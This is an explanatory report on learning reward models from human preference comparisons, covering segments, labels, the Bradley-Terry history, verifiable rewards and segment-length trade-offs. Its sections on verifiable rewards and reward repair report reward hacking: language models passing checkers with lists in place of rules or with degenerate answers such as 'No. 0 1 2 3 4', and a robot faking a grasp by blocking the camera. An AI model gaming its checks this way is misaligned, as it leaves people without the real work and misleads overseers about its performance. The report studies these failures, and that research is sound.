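# Learning reward models from human preference comparisons: segments, labels, reward models and policies

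## The parts of the method and how they fit together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards. In learning from human preferences, a separate model produces them instead. People watch pairs of short recordings of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, and the model learns from their choices. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it has since become an important tool for building language models, the systems behind chatbots.

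### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A robot that has to cross a room is an *agent*, the thing that acts. The floor, the chairs and the far wall make up its *environment*. At each time *step*, the agent receives an *observation*, here the readings of a camera and a bumper, and responds with an *action*, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment changes, and the agent receives the next observation. Many papers use the word *state* where others use *observation*. The state is the whole situation, including anything the sensors miss, such as a toy behind the sofa, so the two words mean the same thing only when the sensors miss nothing.

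A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, which starts with the robot at the door and ends when it reaches the far wall or runs out of time.

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to an observation and an action, with higher numbers being better. For example, it might give a robot one point per metre driven. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a robot that drives straight across a six-metre room gets a return of 6. It gets the same return if it hits every chair on the way, and problems like this are one reason people look for alternatives to writing reward functions themselves.

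Most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives three steps late counts for about 0.73 of a point. A quick crossing therefore has a higher return than a slow one over the same six metres.

Training changes the *policy*, the rule that chooses the next action from the observation. For example, "Reverse if the bumper is pressed, otherwise drive forward" is a policy. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers. Some policies give a single action for each observation, while others give every available action a probability and draw one at random according to those probabilities. In both cases, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many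 episodes.

### Segments, labels and the reward model

All of this assumes that a reward function is available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the environment supplies no reward, but that a person can compare two pieces of behaviour.

The piece of behaviour is a *segment*, a short stretch of a trajectory. Formally, a segment of k steps is

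σ = ((o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), …, (oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)),

where each o is an observation and each a is the action that the agent took on receiving it. The numbering restarts at 0 for every segment, wherever in the episode the stretch began. Rewards do not appear in the formula. A segment records what happened and carries no verdict on it. In the 2017 experiments people saw segments as film clips of one to two seconds.

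The *labeller* is the person who compares two segments. A *preference label*, written μ, records whether the labeller judged the first segment better, the second better, or the two equal. A database stores each label with its two segments as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ). *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which segments to show people, still uses this triple, but with different letters.

The *reward model*, written r̂, is a reward function learned from those labels. The hat is standard statistical notation for an estimate. Like a hand-written reward function, r̂ takes one observation and one action and returns one number, so it can replace the hand-written function. Christiano and colleagues point out that once r̂ has computed the rewards, the rest is a traditional reinforcement learning problem, and any algorithm that suits the task can be used.

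There is a mismatch to deal with, because the labeller judges a whole segment while the reward model scores single steps. Addition bridges the gap. The sum of the rewards over one segment is its *partial return*, and the reward model counts as a good fit when the segments that people prefer tend to have the higher partial returns. (The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula from statistics, turns the difference between two partial returns into a probability of choosing one segment over the other.)

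The method uses a reward model because having a person score all of the agent's behaviour would take too much time. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged direct human scoring on that scale "prohibitively expensive". *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the same work, reports that the human operator has to review only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The reward model has to score the rest, and nobody checks most of those scores.

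### Once round the loop with the robot

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that two numbers describe each step of the robot's drive: the metres it covered and the bumps it suffered. The reward model is a weighted sum,

r̂ = w₁ · metres + w₂ · bumps,

and its whole content lies in the two weights, w₁ and w₂. Nobody sets them by hand. One would expect w₁ to come out positive and w₂ negative, but it is for the labels to settle that. Segments last three steps, so k = 3.

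The loop begins with the policy, which drives the robot across the room repeatedly while a recorder stores the trajectories. An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random, so the first segments that people see are dull.

A selection program then cuts segments out of the trajectories and pairs them. In one pair, segment A shows the robot driving one metre at each of three steps and clipping a chair on the second. In segment B, the robot drives one metre, stops short of the chair, and spends the other two steps turning.

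| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 1 m, no bump | 1 m, 1 bump | 1 m, no bump | 3 m, 1 bump |
| Segment B | 1 m, no bump | 0 m, no bump | 0 m, no bump | 1 m, no bumps |

The labeller watches A and B and prefers B. Since A comes first in the pair and B second, the label is "second better". It contains no information about chairs or about how much better B was.

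Next, a fitting procedure adjusts the reward model's weights. The weighted sum gives A a partial return of 3w₁ + w₂ and B a partial return of w₁. The label favors B, so fitting to it shifts the weights to raise B's partial return relative to A's. With many labels, the procedure searches for the pair of weights that best fits all of them together.

The reward model then gives a number to every step of the robot's driving, most of which no person will ever watch. The reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the sum of these numbers. The changed policy drives differently, which yields new trajectories, new pairs and new labels.

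Each component has its own input and output:

| Component | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | an observation | an action |
| Environment | an action | the next observation |
| Selection program | trajectories | pairs of segments |
| Labeller | a pair of segments | a preference label μ |
| Fitting procedure | the stored triples | new weights for the reward model |
| Reward model r̂ | an observation and an action | a predicted reward |
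| Reinforcement learning algorithm | trajectories with predicted rewards | a changed policy |

The policy chooses actions, and the reward model scores behaviour. The labels train only the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the learning of the goal from the learning of the behaviour that achieves it. In principle, one can therefore discard a policy and train another on the same reward model. However, the labeller's opinion affects the policy only through r̂. If the weights in r̂ penalise bumps too little, the algorithm will produce a robot that bumps into things, however clearly the labeller disliked bumps.

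Systems differ in how closely they link collecting comparisons, training the reward model and training the policy. Christiano and colleagues did all three at the same time. The drone system in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the reward model offline, on a collection of human judgements, before training the policy. Its set-up is close to the robot in the room, since people compare two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. They also record the reasons for their choices, and the policy trains on both the learned reward and a hand-written task reward. Whether to include either of these is a design decision, and most systems don't record reasons.

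In the 2017 work, the policy and the reward model were both deep neural networks, with far more than two weights. For the Atari games, the reward model took the last four observations as input, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Some of the earlier methods that led to this one did use a weighted sum.

### Where the method came from

People were deriving numbers from comparisons long before machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly will not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used the proportion of answers each way to calculate how far apart the specimens are. In the simplest version of his law, a specimen that wins half its comparisons with another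 has the same value on the scale. One that wins 84 per cent is 1.41 units higher, where a unit is the spread in the observer's impressions of a single specimen. If the observer were perfectly consistent, the method would give the order of the specimens but not the distances between them.

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where it helps to offer only two samples at a time because people's senses tire, as Bradley explains in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). In one of the original examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judged every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 only once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled scores of 8, 12 and 10 suggest that the diets were of similar quality and hide the judges'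 sharp disagreement about diet 1. Fitting one reward model to many people's labels pools their judgments in the same way.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the same model in the late 1920s while working on how to rate chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, and they collect many other arguments that lead to it.

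None of this work involved an agent. Around 2011, researchers began using preferences to train robots, under the name *preference-based reinforcement learning*. That year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a now-familiar loop in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones, an algorithm uses the rankings to learn an estimate of the return, and the robot uses the estimate to produce new candidate policies. Like the r̂ of the room-crossing robot, the estimate was a weighted sum, but its terms were the fractions of time the robot had spent in each of many sensor conditions. The expert had to judge whole demonstrations, and Akrour and colleagues thought the approach would be practical only if a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings were enough.

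In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* made the comparisons smaller by showing the expert two short "trajectory snippets" that began from the same state. The snippets were ten steps long in every test task except a bicycle simulator with very fine time steps, where they were 300 steps long, or a few seconds of riding. The algorithm tried to infer a target policy that the expert had in mind, without using a reward model, and assumed that the expert would favour whichever snippet looked more like that policy. The experts were programs that answered according to a known target policy, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works with people.

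Also in 2012, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, set out a formal framework. One example it gives of feedback that ordinary reinforcement learning could not use is chess commentary, where an annotator marks a move as good, dubious or a blunder without attaching a number to it. In the framework, two trajectories can be *incomparable*, for instance when one is better on one objective and worse on another. The design that prevailed, a reward model, cannot represent this because it gives every segment a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But standard algorithms can use that number directly as a reward.

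Christiano and colleagues' 2017 contribution was mainly scale. They credited their basic approach to later work by Akrour's group, and their way of questioning people to Wilson and colleagues. The earlier systems had handled tasks with about four degrees of freedom, or small discrete tasks, and relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 system handled Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, without hand-coded features. It needed roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the later Akrour systems, but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of the whole trajectories that the earlier experts had judged.

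### The same parts under other names

The same terms apply to language models with little change. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the behaviour that people compare, and the language model is the policy. The glossary of Lambert's RLHF Book defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. The labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) writes as r(x, y), takes in the prompt x and the response y and outputs one score for the whole response. In this basic form, the model doesn't interact with an environment between the prompt and the end of the response, so the segment is the whole episode. Unlike the robot's policy, which begins with random movements, a language model has already learned to write from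 a large body of text before anyone compares its responses.

The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came into use in the early 2020s, at first as another name for preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it more broadly, for any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's objective. Comparisons are one of several kinds of feedback this definition covers.

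The parts have many synonyms in the literature. "Clip" and "snippet" usually mean a segment, and some authors say "trajectory" even when they mean a short piece of one. "Expert", "annotator", "rater" and "overseer" all mean the labeller. "Reward predictor" means the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues use both terms in the same paper.

"Preference model" has two meanings. Some laboratories, including Anthropic, have used it for the reward model itself. Elsewhere it means an assumption about how people's choices depend on the reward, as in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). That paper compares the assumption that people choose by partial return with the assumption that they choose by regret, which is how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. In this report, "preference model" always means an assumption of this kind.

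Symbols vary between papers, as the terms do. In this method σ stands for a segment, but Fürnkranz and colleagues use it for a full trajectory, and papers on language models often use it for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry formula.

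## Deciding whether to write the reward by hand or learn it

Direct reward specification means writing the reward function by hand, as a formula or a program. For the robot crossing the room, the designer chooses w₁ and w₂ instead of fitting them to labels. A designer might reasonably give one point per metre and subtract one per bump. Segment A then scores 3 − 1 = 2 and segment B scores 1, so training would favour the drive that clipped the chair, although the labeller preferred the other one. Segment B scores higher only if the penalty for a bump is more than two points. Few people could have given that figure in advance, though most could say at a glance which drive they liked better.

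### A backflip written by hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of its work with DeepMind, includes a complete hand-written reward to set beside a learned one. The robot is the Hopper, a simulated leg with a torso and three motorised joints, and the task is a backflip. At each step the function computes

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 · height + 0.1 · vel_act + 0.05 · backslide).

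*Backroll* is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards. It multiplies everything else, so a robot that jumps high without rotating gets no reward, and one that rotates forwards normally gets a negative reward. *Height* is the torso's height, so rotating in the air gets more reward than rolling on the floor.

*Vel_act* stands for joint effort. For each of the three joints, the function multiplies the motor's torque by the joint's angular velocity, then adds the products. The sum is positive when the motors drive the movement and negative when they brake it. Many robot rewards penalise effort to save energy, but this one increases with it, presumably because a flip needs a hard push-off. *Backslide* is the speed of backwards travel and has the smallest weight.

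Suppose the torso is turning at 5 radians per second at a height of 1.5 metres, with a vel_act of 2 and a backslide of 1. The expression in brackets equals 1.7, so the reward is 8.5. At a height of half a metre, the same movement earns 7.0. Rotation therefore counts for most of the reward, and the other terms adjust it. No term rewards completing the turn or landing on the foot, so the designers had to hope that rewarding rotation would produce both.

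Writing a reward function for the flip by hand took two hours, and the function worked. The learned reward took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI judged the flip from the hand-written function "a lot less elegant" than the one from the learned reward.

That verdict rests on one pair of videos. The people who gave it had developed the method, and Christiano and colleagues state that they supplied the backflip labels themselves, so the learned reward should match their taste. They also wrote that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for their new behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with the published function. The comparison better supports the claim that learning a reward saves labour, because a backflip is easy to judge but hard to describe.

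Human labels can also improve on a hand-written reward term. The standard reward for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, includes a bonus for staying upright. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The policy trained on their answers scored higher on the standard reward than a policy trained on labels computed from that reward. Human labels worked less well in Atari games, which come with a score. On Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

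### How well a formula matches its author's judgement

Merk, Geles and colleagues at the University of Zurich measured this in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* for a drone flying a powerloop, a continuous vertical circle. Their hand-written reward adds the drone's speed along the target circle, capped at a maximum and weighted by 0.5. It subtracts three times the drone's distance from the plane of the circle, and also subtracts a small penalty for jerky commands.

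The annotator who compared the clips had also designed the reward. Of 1,064 pairs, the annotator called 76 ties and could not decide on 64, which the team discarded. In 561 of the other 924 pairs, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher total under the hand-written reward. That is 60.7 per cent agreement, compared with about 50 per cent for choosing at random.

The Zurich team attributes the disagreement to the formula. Observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which are difficult to score one step at a time. This is plausible, but there was only one annotator, so the disagreement could also come from inconsistent judgments. In addition, the selection program chose many pairs because its reward models disagreed on them. Those pairs are likely to be close calls, so agreement might well be higher on randomly drawn pairs.

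The study's best-known result comes from a separate experiment, in which a program supplied 1,000 labels by always choosing the clip with the higher hand-written reward. The study's new method trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Its policies reached an average best score of 382.4 on the hand-written reward, which the study reports as 88.4 per cent of the 432.4 reached by policies trained directly on that reward. The standard preference method reached 238.9, or 55.2 per cent.

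In this experiment the hand-written reward both generated the labels and scored the results. The percentages therefore measure how well each method recovers a known formula from comparisons, not how well anyone thinks the drone flies. The formula matched its own author's choice in only three pairs out of five, so a policy could fly better and still score worse. The averages also come from three runs each, and the scores from direct training had a standard deviation of 190.8, so the 50-point gap between direct training and the new method could easily be due to chance.

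The team also trained a policy on the annotator's real labels, and it flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone. Training took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the labelling. They then used human labels to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward. This second result is a stronger argument for preferences than either percentage, though the team did not have independent observers rate the flying. They also point out that a person watching a clip cannot see some things, such as energy use, which a formula can easily include.

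### When a program can check the result

A written reward is usually the better choice when a program can decide whether the answer is right. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a test suite runs a piece of code, and a game ends in a win or a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds factual questions that a database can answer. Training language models on such checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the method needs neither human comparisons nor a reward model.

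A hand-written reward program gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its 2025 reasoning model R1, it rewarded accuracy and format by rule and left out neural reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. *Reward hacking* means that the policy earns more reward while doing the intended task worse, and a learned reward is vulnerable to it wherever the model's scores are wrong.

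Automatic checks can also reward wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls such answers the only failure mode of verifiable rewards, and experiments in 2026 suggest that it is a large one.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. The model sees what cars each train has and whether it goes east or west, and must state a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule sorts the listed trains correctly. Some models passed by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east") instead of stating a general rule. The researchers caught this by renaming the trains, which makes such a list fail but doesn't affect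 a real rule.

Models trained with verifiable rewards, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family from 2025, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. With GPT-5-mini, the number of lists rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The models compared here differ in many other ways, so the team also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The gap between the reward and performance on renamed puzzles kept growing under the ordinary checker but stayed near zero under one that renamed the trains. These results cover only one kind of puzzle, but there a better checking program was enough to fix the problem.

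A better program is harder to find when the check covers only part of what the user wants. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an added formal constraint. One asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and the checker gave it full marks. AI judges gave that answer 2.00 out of 10, and gave the model's answer to the same request without the constraint 9.33.

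Training on the check makes this worse. Across five set-ups with small models, it raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Some earlier work addresses this by adding the score of a learned reward model. Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid using a second model, so they instead gave a bonus to responses that met at least one constraint and whose probability, given the request alone, fell between two reference values taken from the model before training. Quality was then 4.59, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 34.64, less than half the earlier gain.

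Researchers disagree about how much an imperfect checker matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In the first, training tolerates the checker's errors, and any gaming was already present in the model before training. In the second, training amplifies the gaming. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the first account for tasks that an AI model grades against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

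The choice may depend partly on whether the reward tends to accept bad answers or reject good ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a study of small models on a single task, the damage from wrongly accepting answers was 2.3 times steeper than the damage from wrongly rejecting them. This makes sense because a policy can learn to repeat a bad answer that earns a reward, while failing to reward a good answer only slows learning. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* the checker before training, which means testing it on many odd inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts.

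### Using checks and learned rewards together

Companies often use both kinds of reward in training one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its newer models, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model being trained also grades responses against rubrics, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Much of the human judgement now goes into the rubrics.

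In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. They evaluated the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, using another AI model as the judge.

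| Reward and prompts | MATH500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2, % won |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Checker, maths | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Reward model, maths | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Reward model, chat | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Checker for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |

A reward model with no access to reference answers produced maths scores almost as high as the checker did, although the checker kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems and on code. For conversation, the reward model was clearly better, especially with chat prompts. A checker's 1 and a reward model's score are in different units, so Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 when mixing the two.

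These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's reason for avoiding neural reward models in R1-Zero. The most likely explanation is that each run here lasted only 60 rounds, which gives a policy little time to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Correcting a written reward with preferences

A designer can also keep the formula and learn only a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the way people usually fix a bad reward. They write a formula, train a policy, watch what it does and edit the formula, over and over. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, automates the editing. The repaired reward is

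r̂ = r_written + g,

where g is a neural network that adds to or subtracts from the reward at each step. It starts at zero.

Each round begins by training a new policy on the current r̂. The method also needs a *reference policy*, an existing policy that behaves acceptably but may be mediocre. The labeller compares complete runs of the two policies, and a fitting procedure updates g. When the new policy exploits the formula, the labeller will usually prefer the reference run, and that label shows where the formula gives too much reward.

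Fitting g to the labels alone leaves a choice open. If the formula ranks a pair wrongly, g can raise the better run or lower the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual measure of fit:

loss = misfit to labels + λ₁ · (g² on both runs of pairs that the formula ranks correctly) + λ₂ · (g² on the better run of pairs that it ranks wrongly).

The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the formula already agrees with the labeller. The λ₂ penalty discourages changes to the preferred run, so that the correction falls mainly on the worse one. In the room-crossing example, the formula gives the robot one point per metre and minus one per bump. Suppose it gives complete run A 2 points and complete run B 1, but the labeller prefers B. The λ₂ penalty keeps B near 1, so g has to take more than one point off A. After many such pairs, the deductions should be concentrated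 on the steps with bumps. This design suits formulas that reward bad behaviour too highly, which its inventors think is the usual mistake. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so g can still raise rewards later if that is needed to match the labels.

The researchers tested the method on four simulations with known faults in their hand-written rewards. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed blocked a motorway's on-ramp, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast. In another, a controller saved money on diabetes treatment in ways that harmed the patient's health. In the third, a lockdown planner kept restrictions high when infections were low, because its reward omitted the political downsides. In the fourth, a toy grid, an agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn reward at a sprinkler that only made them look watered.

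After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than all the alternatives in three simulations and tied with learning a reward from scratch in the traffic simulation. The reference policy was important. A rival method that learned a correction from the new policy's own runs got stuck on the tomato grid, where the agent kept heading for the sprinkler and never produced runs that visited most of the tomatoes.

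A program supplied all the labels, using the true reward with some random error. Each round used 361 comparisons for the grid and for traffic, 1,521 for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic. Two rounds of the pandemic task therefore take 12,482 comparisons of complete runs, which is fewer than learning from scratch needed but still a lot to ask of people. Repairs also don't always last. In the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

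### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations are another way to convey a goal without writing a formula. A person performs the task, and the system either copies the behaviour (*imitation learning*) or works out a reward function that would explain it (*inverse reinforcement learning*). Both require someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person may not be able to control a robot well if it has many joints and a body unlike a human's. To compare two clips, a person only needs to recognise good behaviour. Demonstrations and comparisons can also be used together. In three of the four repair simulations, the reference policy came from imitating recorded behaviour.

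### Questions that decide the choice

Whether to write the reward by hand or learn it depends partly on whether a program can compute success. For the robot in the room, a program can measure whether the robot reached the far wall and how often the bumper closed, but it can't easily measure whether the robot drives considerately around people. Many tasks have both kinds of criteria, and one can write the computable part of the reward by hand and learn the rest. It also helps to consider the worst behaviour that would still earn the maximum reward, because training may produce it.

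If no program can judge the result, people need to be able to judge it from what they see in the clip. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. Asking people for more labels will not help if they cannot tell good results from ones that only look good.

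If someone can demonstrate the task, for example by steering the robot across the room by remote control, they can record a few crossings in minutes. These recordings give training a far better starting point than random driving, even if the person steers clumsily and the policy must then be improved with comparisons.

Finally, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong reward can do. With a simulated Hopper it wastes an afternoon, so it makes sense to write a formula, watch the result and try again. An insulin controller that has learned to save money can injure a patient before anyone notices the fault in the formula. In that case, it may be worth collecting thousands of comparisons in a simulator and having a doctor review the policy's decisions before it treats anyone.

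## Choosing segments instead of full episodes

A designer who learns a reward from comparisons must choose how much behaviour to show in each clip. Short segments produce more answers than whole episodes for the same amount of viewing, although the designer cares about whole episodes. Suppose the robot crossing the room has 60 steps before its time runs out. A labeller who compares two full-length runs watches 120 steps and gives one answer. Cutting the same 120 steps into three-step segments like A and B makes 20 pairs, which produce 20 answers.

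Short segments also make it easier to tell why the labeller chose one over the other. If the labeller prefers one 60-step run to another, the cause could be a bump near the door, a detour in the middle or a stop just short of the wall, whereas if the labeller prefers B to A, the cause lies somewhere in three steps. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder as segments get longer.

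A labeller who sees only a segment doesn't see the rest of the run. In segment B, the robot stops short of a chair and turns for two steps. It may be about to drive round the chair or heading back to the door. The labeller has to guess which or ignore the question, though watching the whole run would answer it.

### Clip lengths in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the simulated robots, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25-step clips, or 1.7 seconds, for Atari games. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough guide to how much time clips save.

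The researchers chose the clip length by looking at how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening a clip further would have saved hardly any time. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip for which time was still roughly proportional to length.

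Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Labeling a pair of two-second clips would therefore help more than labeling one pair of one-second clips, but less than labeling two such pairs. The study gives no figures for this, and the best length could well differ for another task.

Single frames did much worse than clips on the simulated robots. The team cut the segments to one step, kept the number of labels at 700, and found that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips. Because a program supplied the labels in this test, the shortfall reflects how little the reward model learns from a label on one step, not difficulty in judging still images. With human labelers, any confusion would add to the shortfall. Clips also help in games where points are rare, because two single frames will usually both earn nothing and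 tie, while two clips are more likely to differ.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses segments of similar length, 50 steps, from four simulated walking and running robots, although each segment is labeled good or bad instead of being compared with another.

### Tracing a label to single steps

The reward model scores each step, but a label constrains only the sum of the scores over a segment. If the reward model is a neural network, it can fit the labeller's preference for B by giving a low score either to the step where the robot hits the chair or to the harmless metre that follows, since both lower the partial return of A. Other pairs may rule out the wrong one, but a longer segment leaves more such alternatives open.

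*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trained a scoring network on comparisons of 64-step segments in ten simulated robot-arm tasks, then used its scores to train policies in two ways. One weighted each action by its own score, and the other weighted every action in a segment by the segment's total score. With 500 comparisons, the policies trained on totals succeeded 78 per cent of the time, while those trained on single-step scores succeeded 67 or 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network. Shortening the stretch over which scores were totalled from 64 steps to eight also reduced the success rate, from 78.2 to 64.3 per cent.

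The team then varied the length of the compared segments. Results from training on single-step scores got sharply worse as segments grew from one step to about 16, and stayed poor for longer segments. Results from training on totals worsened much less.

Single-step scores worked best here when the segments were one step long. This is compatible with the 2017 result because the two experiments held different things constant. Taranovic and colleagues kept the total amount of behaviour about the same, using 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments but 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. Christiano and colleagues kept the number of labels the same. Both results fit the rule that shorter clips are more useful per frame and less useful per label. A program labelled the pairs in Taranovic and colleagues' experiment too, and they point out that a single step gives too little context for a reliable preference.

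Their data also favoured totals, because each segment came from one policy and so its steps were of fairly even quality. They expect finer weighting to work better for segments of mixed quality, such as segment A, in which the robot drives well apart from one bump.

### Spending a fixed viewing budget

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) analyses which segment length makes the best use of labellers' time if watching takes up most of it. The analysis covers a method that trains a policy from segment comparisons without a reward model. Watching N steps in total allows N/(2L) comparisons of segments L steps long, because each comparison uses two segments. With 10,000 steps, that is 200 comparisons at L = 25 and five at L = 1,000.

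Their labeller judges the rewards in the segment plus a guess at what the policy will earn afterwards. The guess can be wrong by up to an amount ν. The analysis then limits the error in estimating how good the policy is:

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν,

where γ is the discount factor and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term comes from the luck of the sample. Segments four times as long double it, because there are fewer of them, and a budget four times as large halves it. The second term comes from the labeller's guess. It shrinks with every extra step, because the guess then concerns a later and more heavily discounted future.

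For the robot, count only the metres, so that each step earns between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9 as before, a budget of 10,000 steps, a 95 per cent probability and a guess that can be two points out:

| Segment length L | Comparisons | Limit on sampling error | Limit on guessing error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
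| 100 | 50 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 6.07 |

These are worst cases, and the best length depends on the assumed ν. Segments can be shorter if the labeller guesses well, and longer segments work better with a larger budget.

Assmus and colleagues tested how the budget affects the best segment length, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps. Their standard budget was 90,000 steps of viewing at each policy update, enough for 45 pairs of full episodes, and they tried six budgets from a sixteenth of that to twice as much. Averaged over 4,000 random seeds, the best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

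The labeller was again a program that knew the true reward. It looked up what followed each segment in the rest of the recording and answered every question 50 times so that the method could estimate how strong the preference was. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the trade-off, but it doesn't establish how long a clip to show a person, since that depends on how well people guess what comes next.

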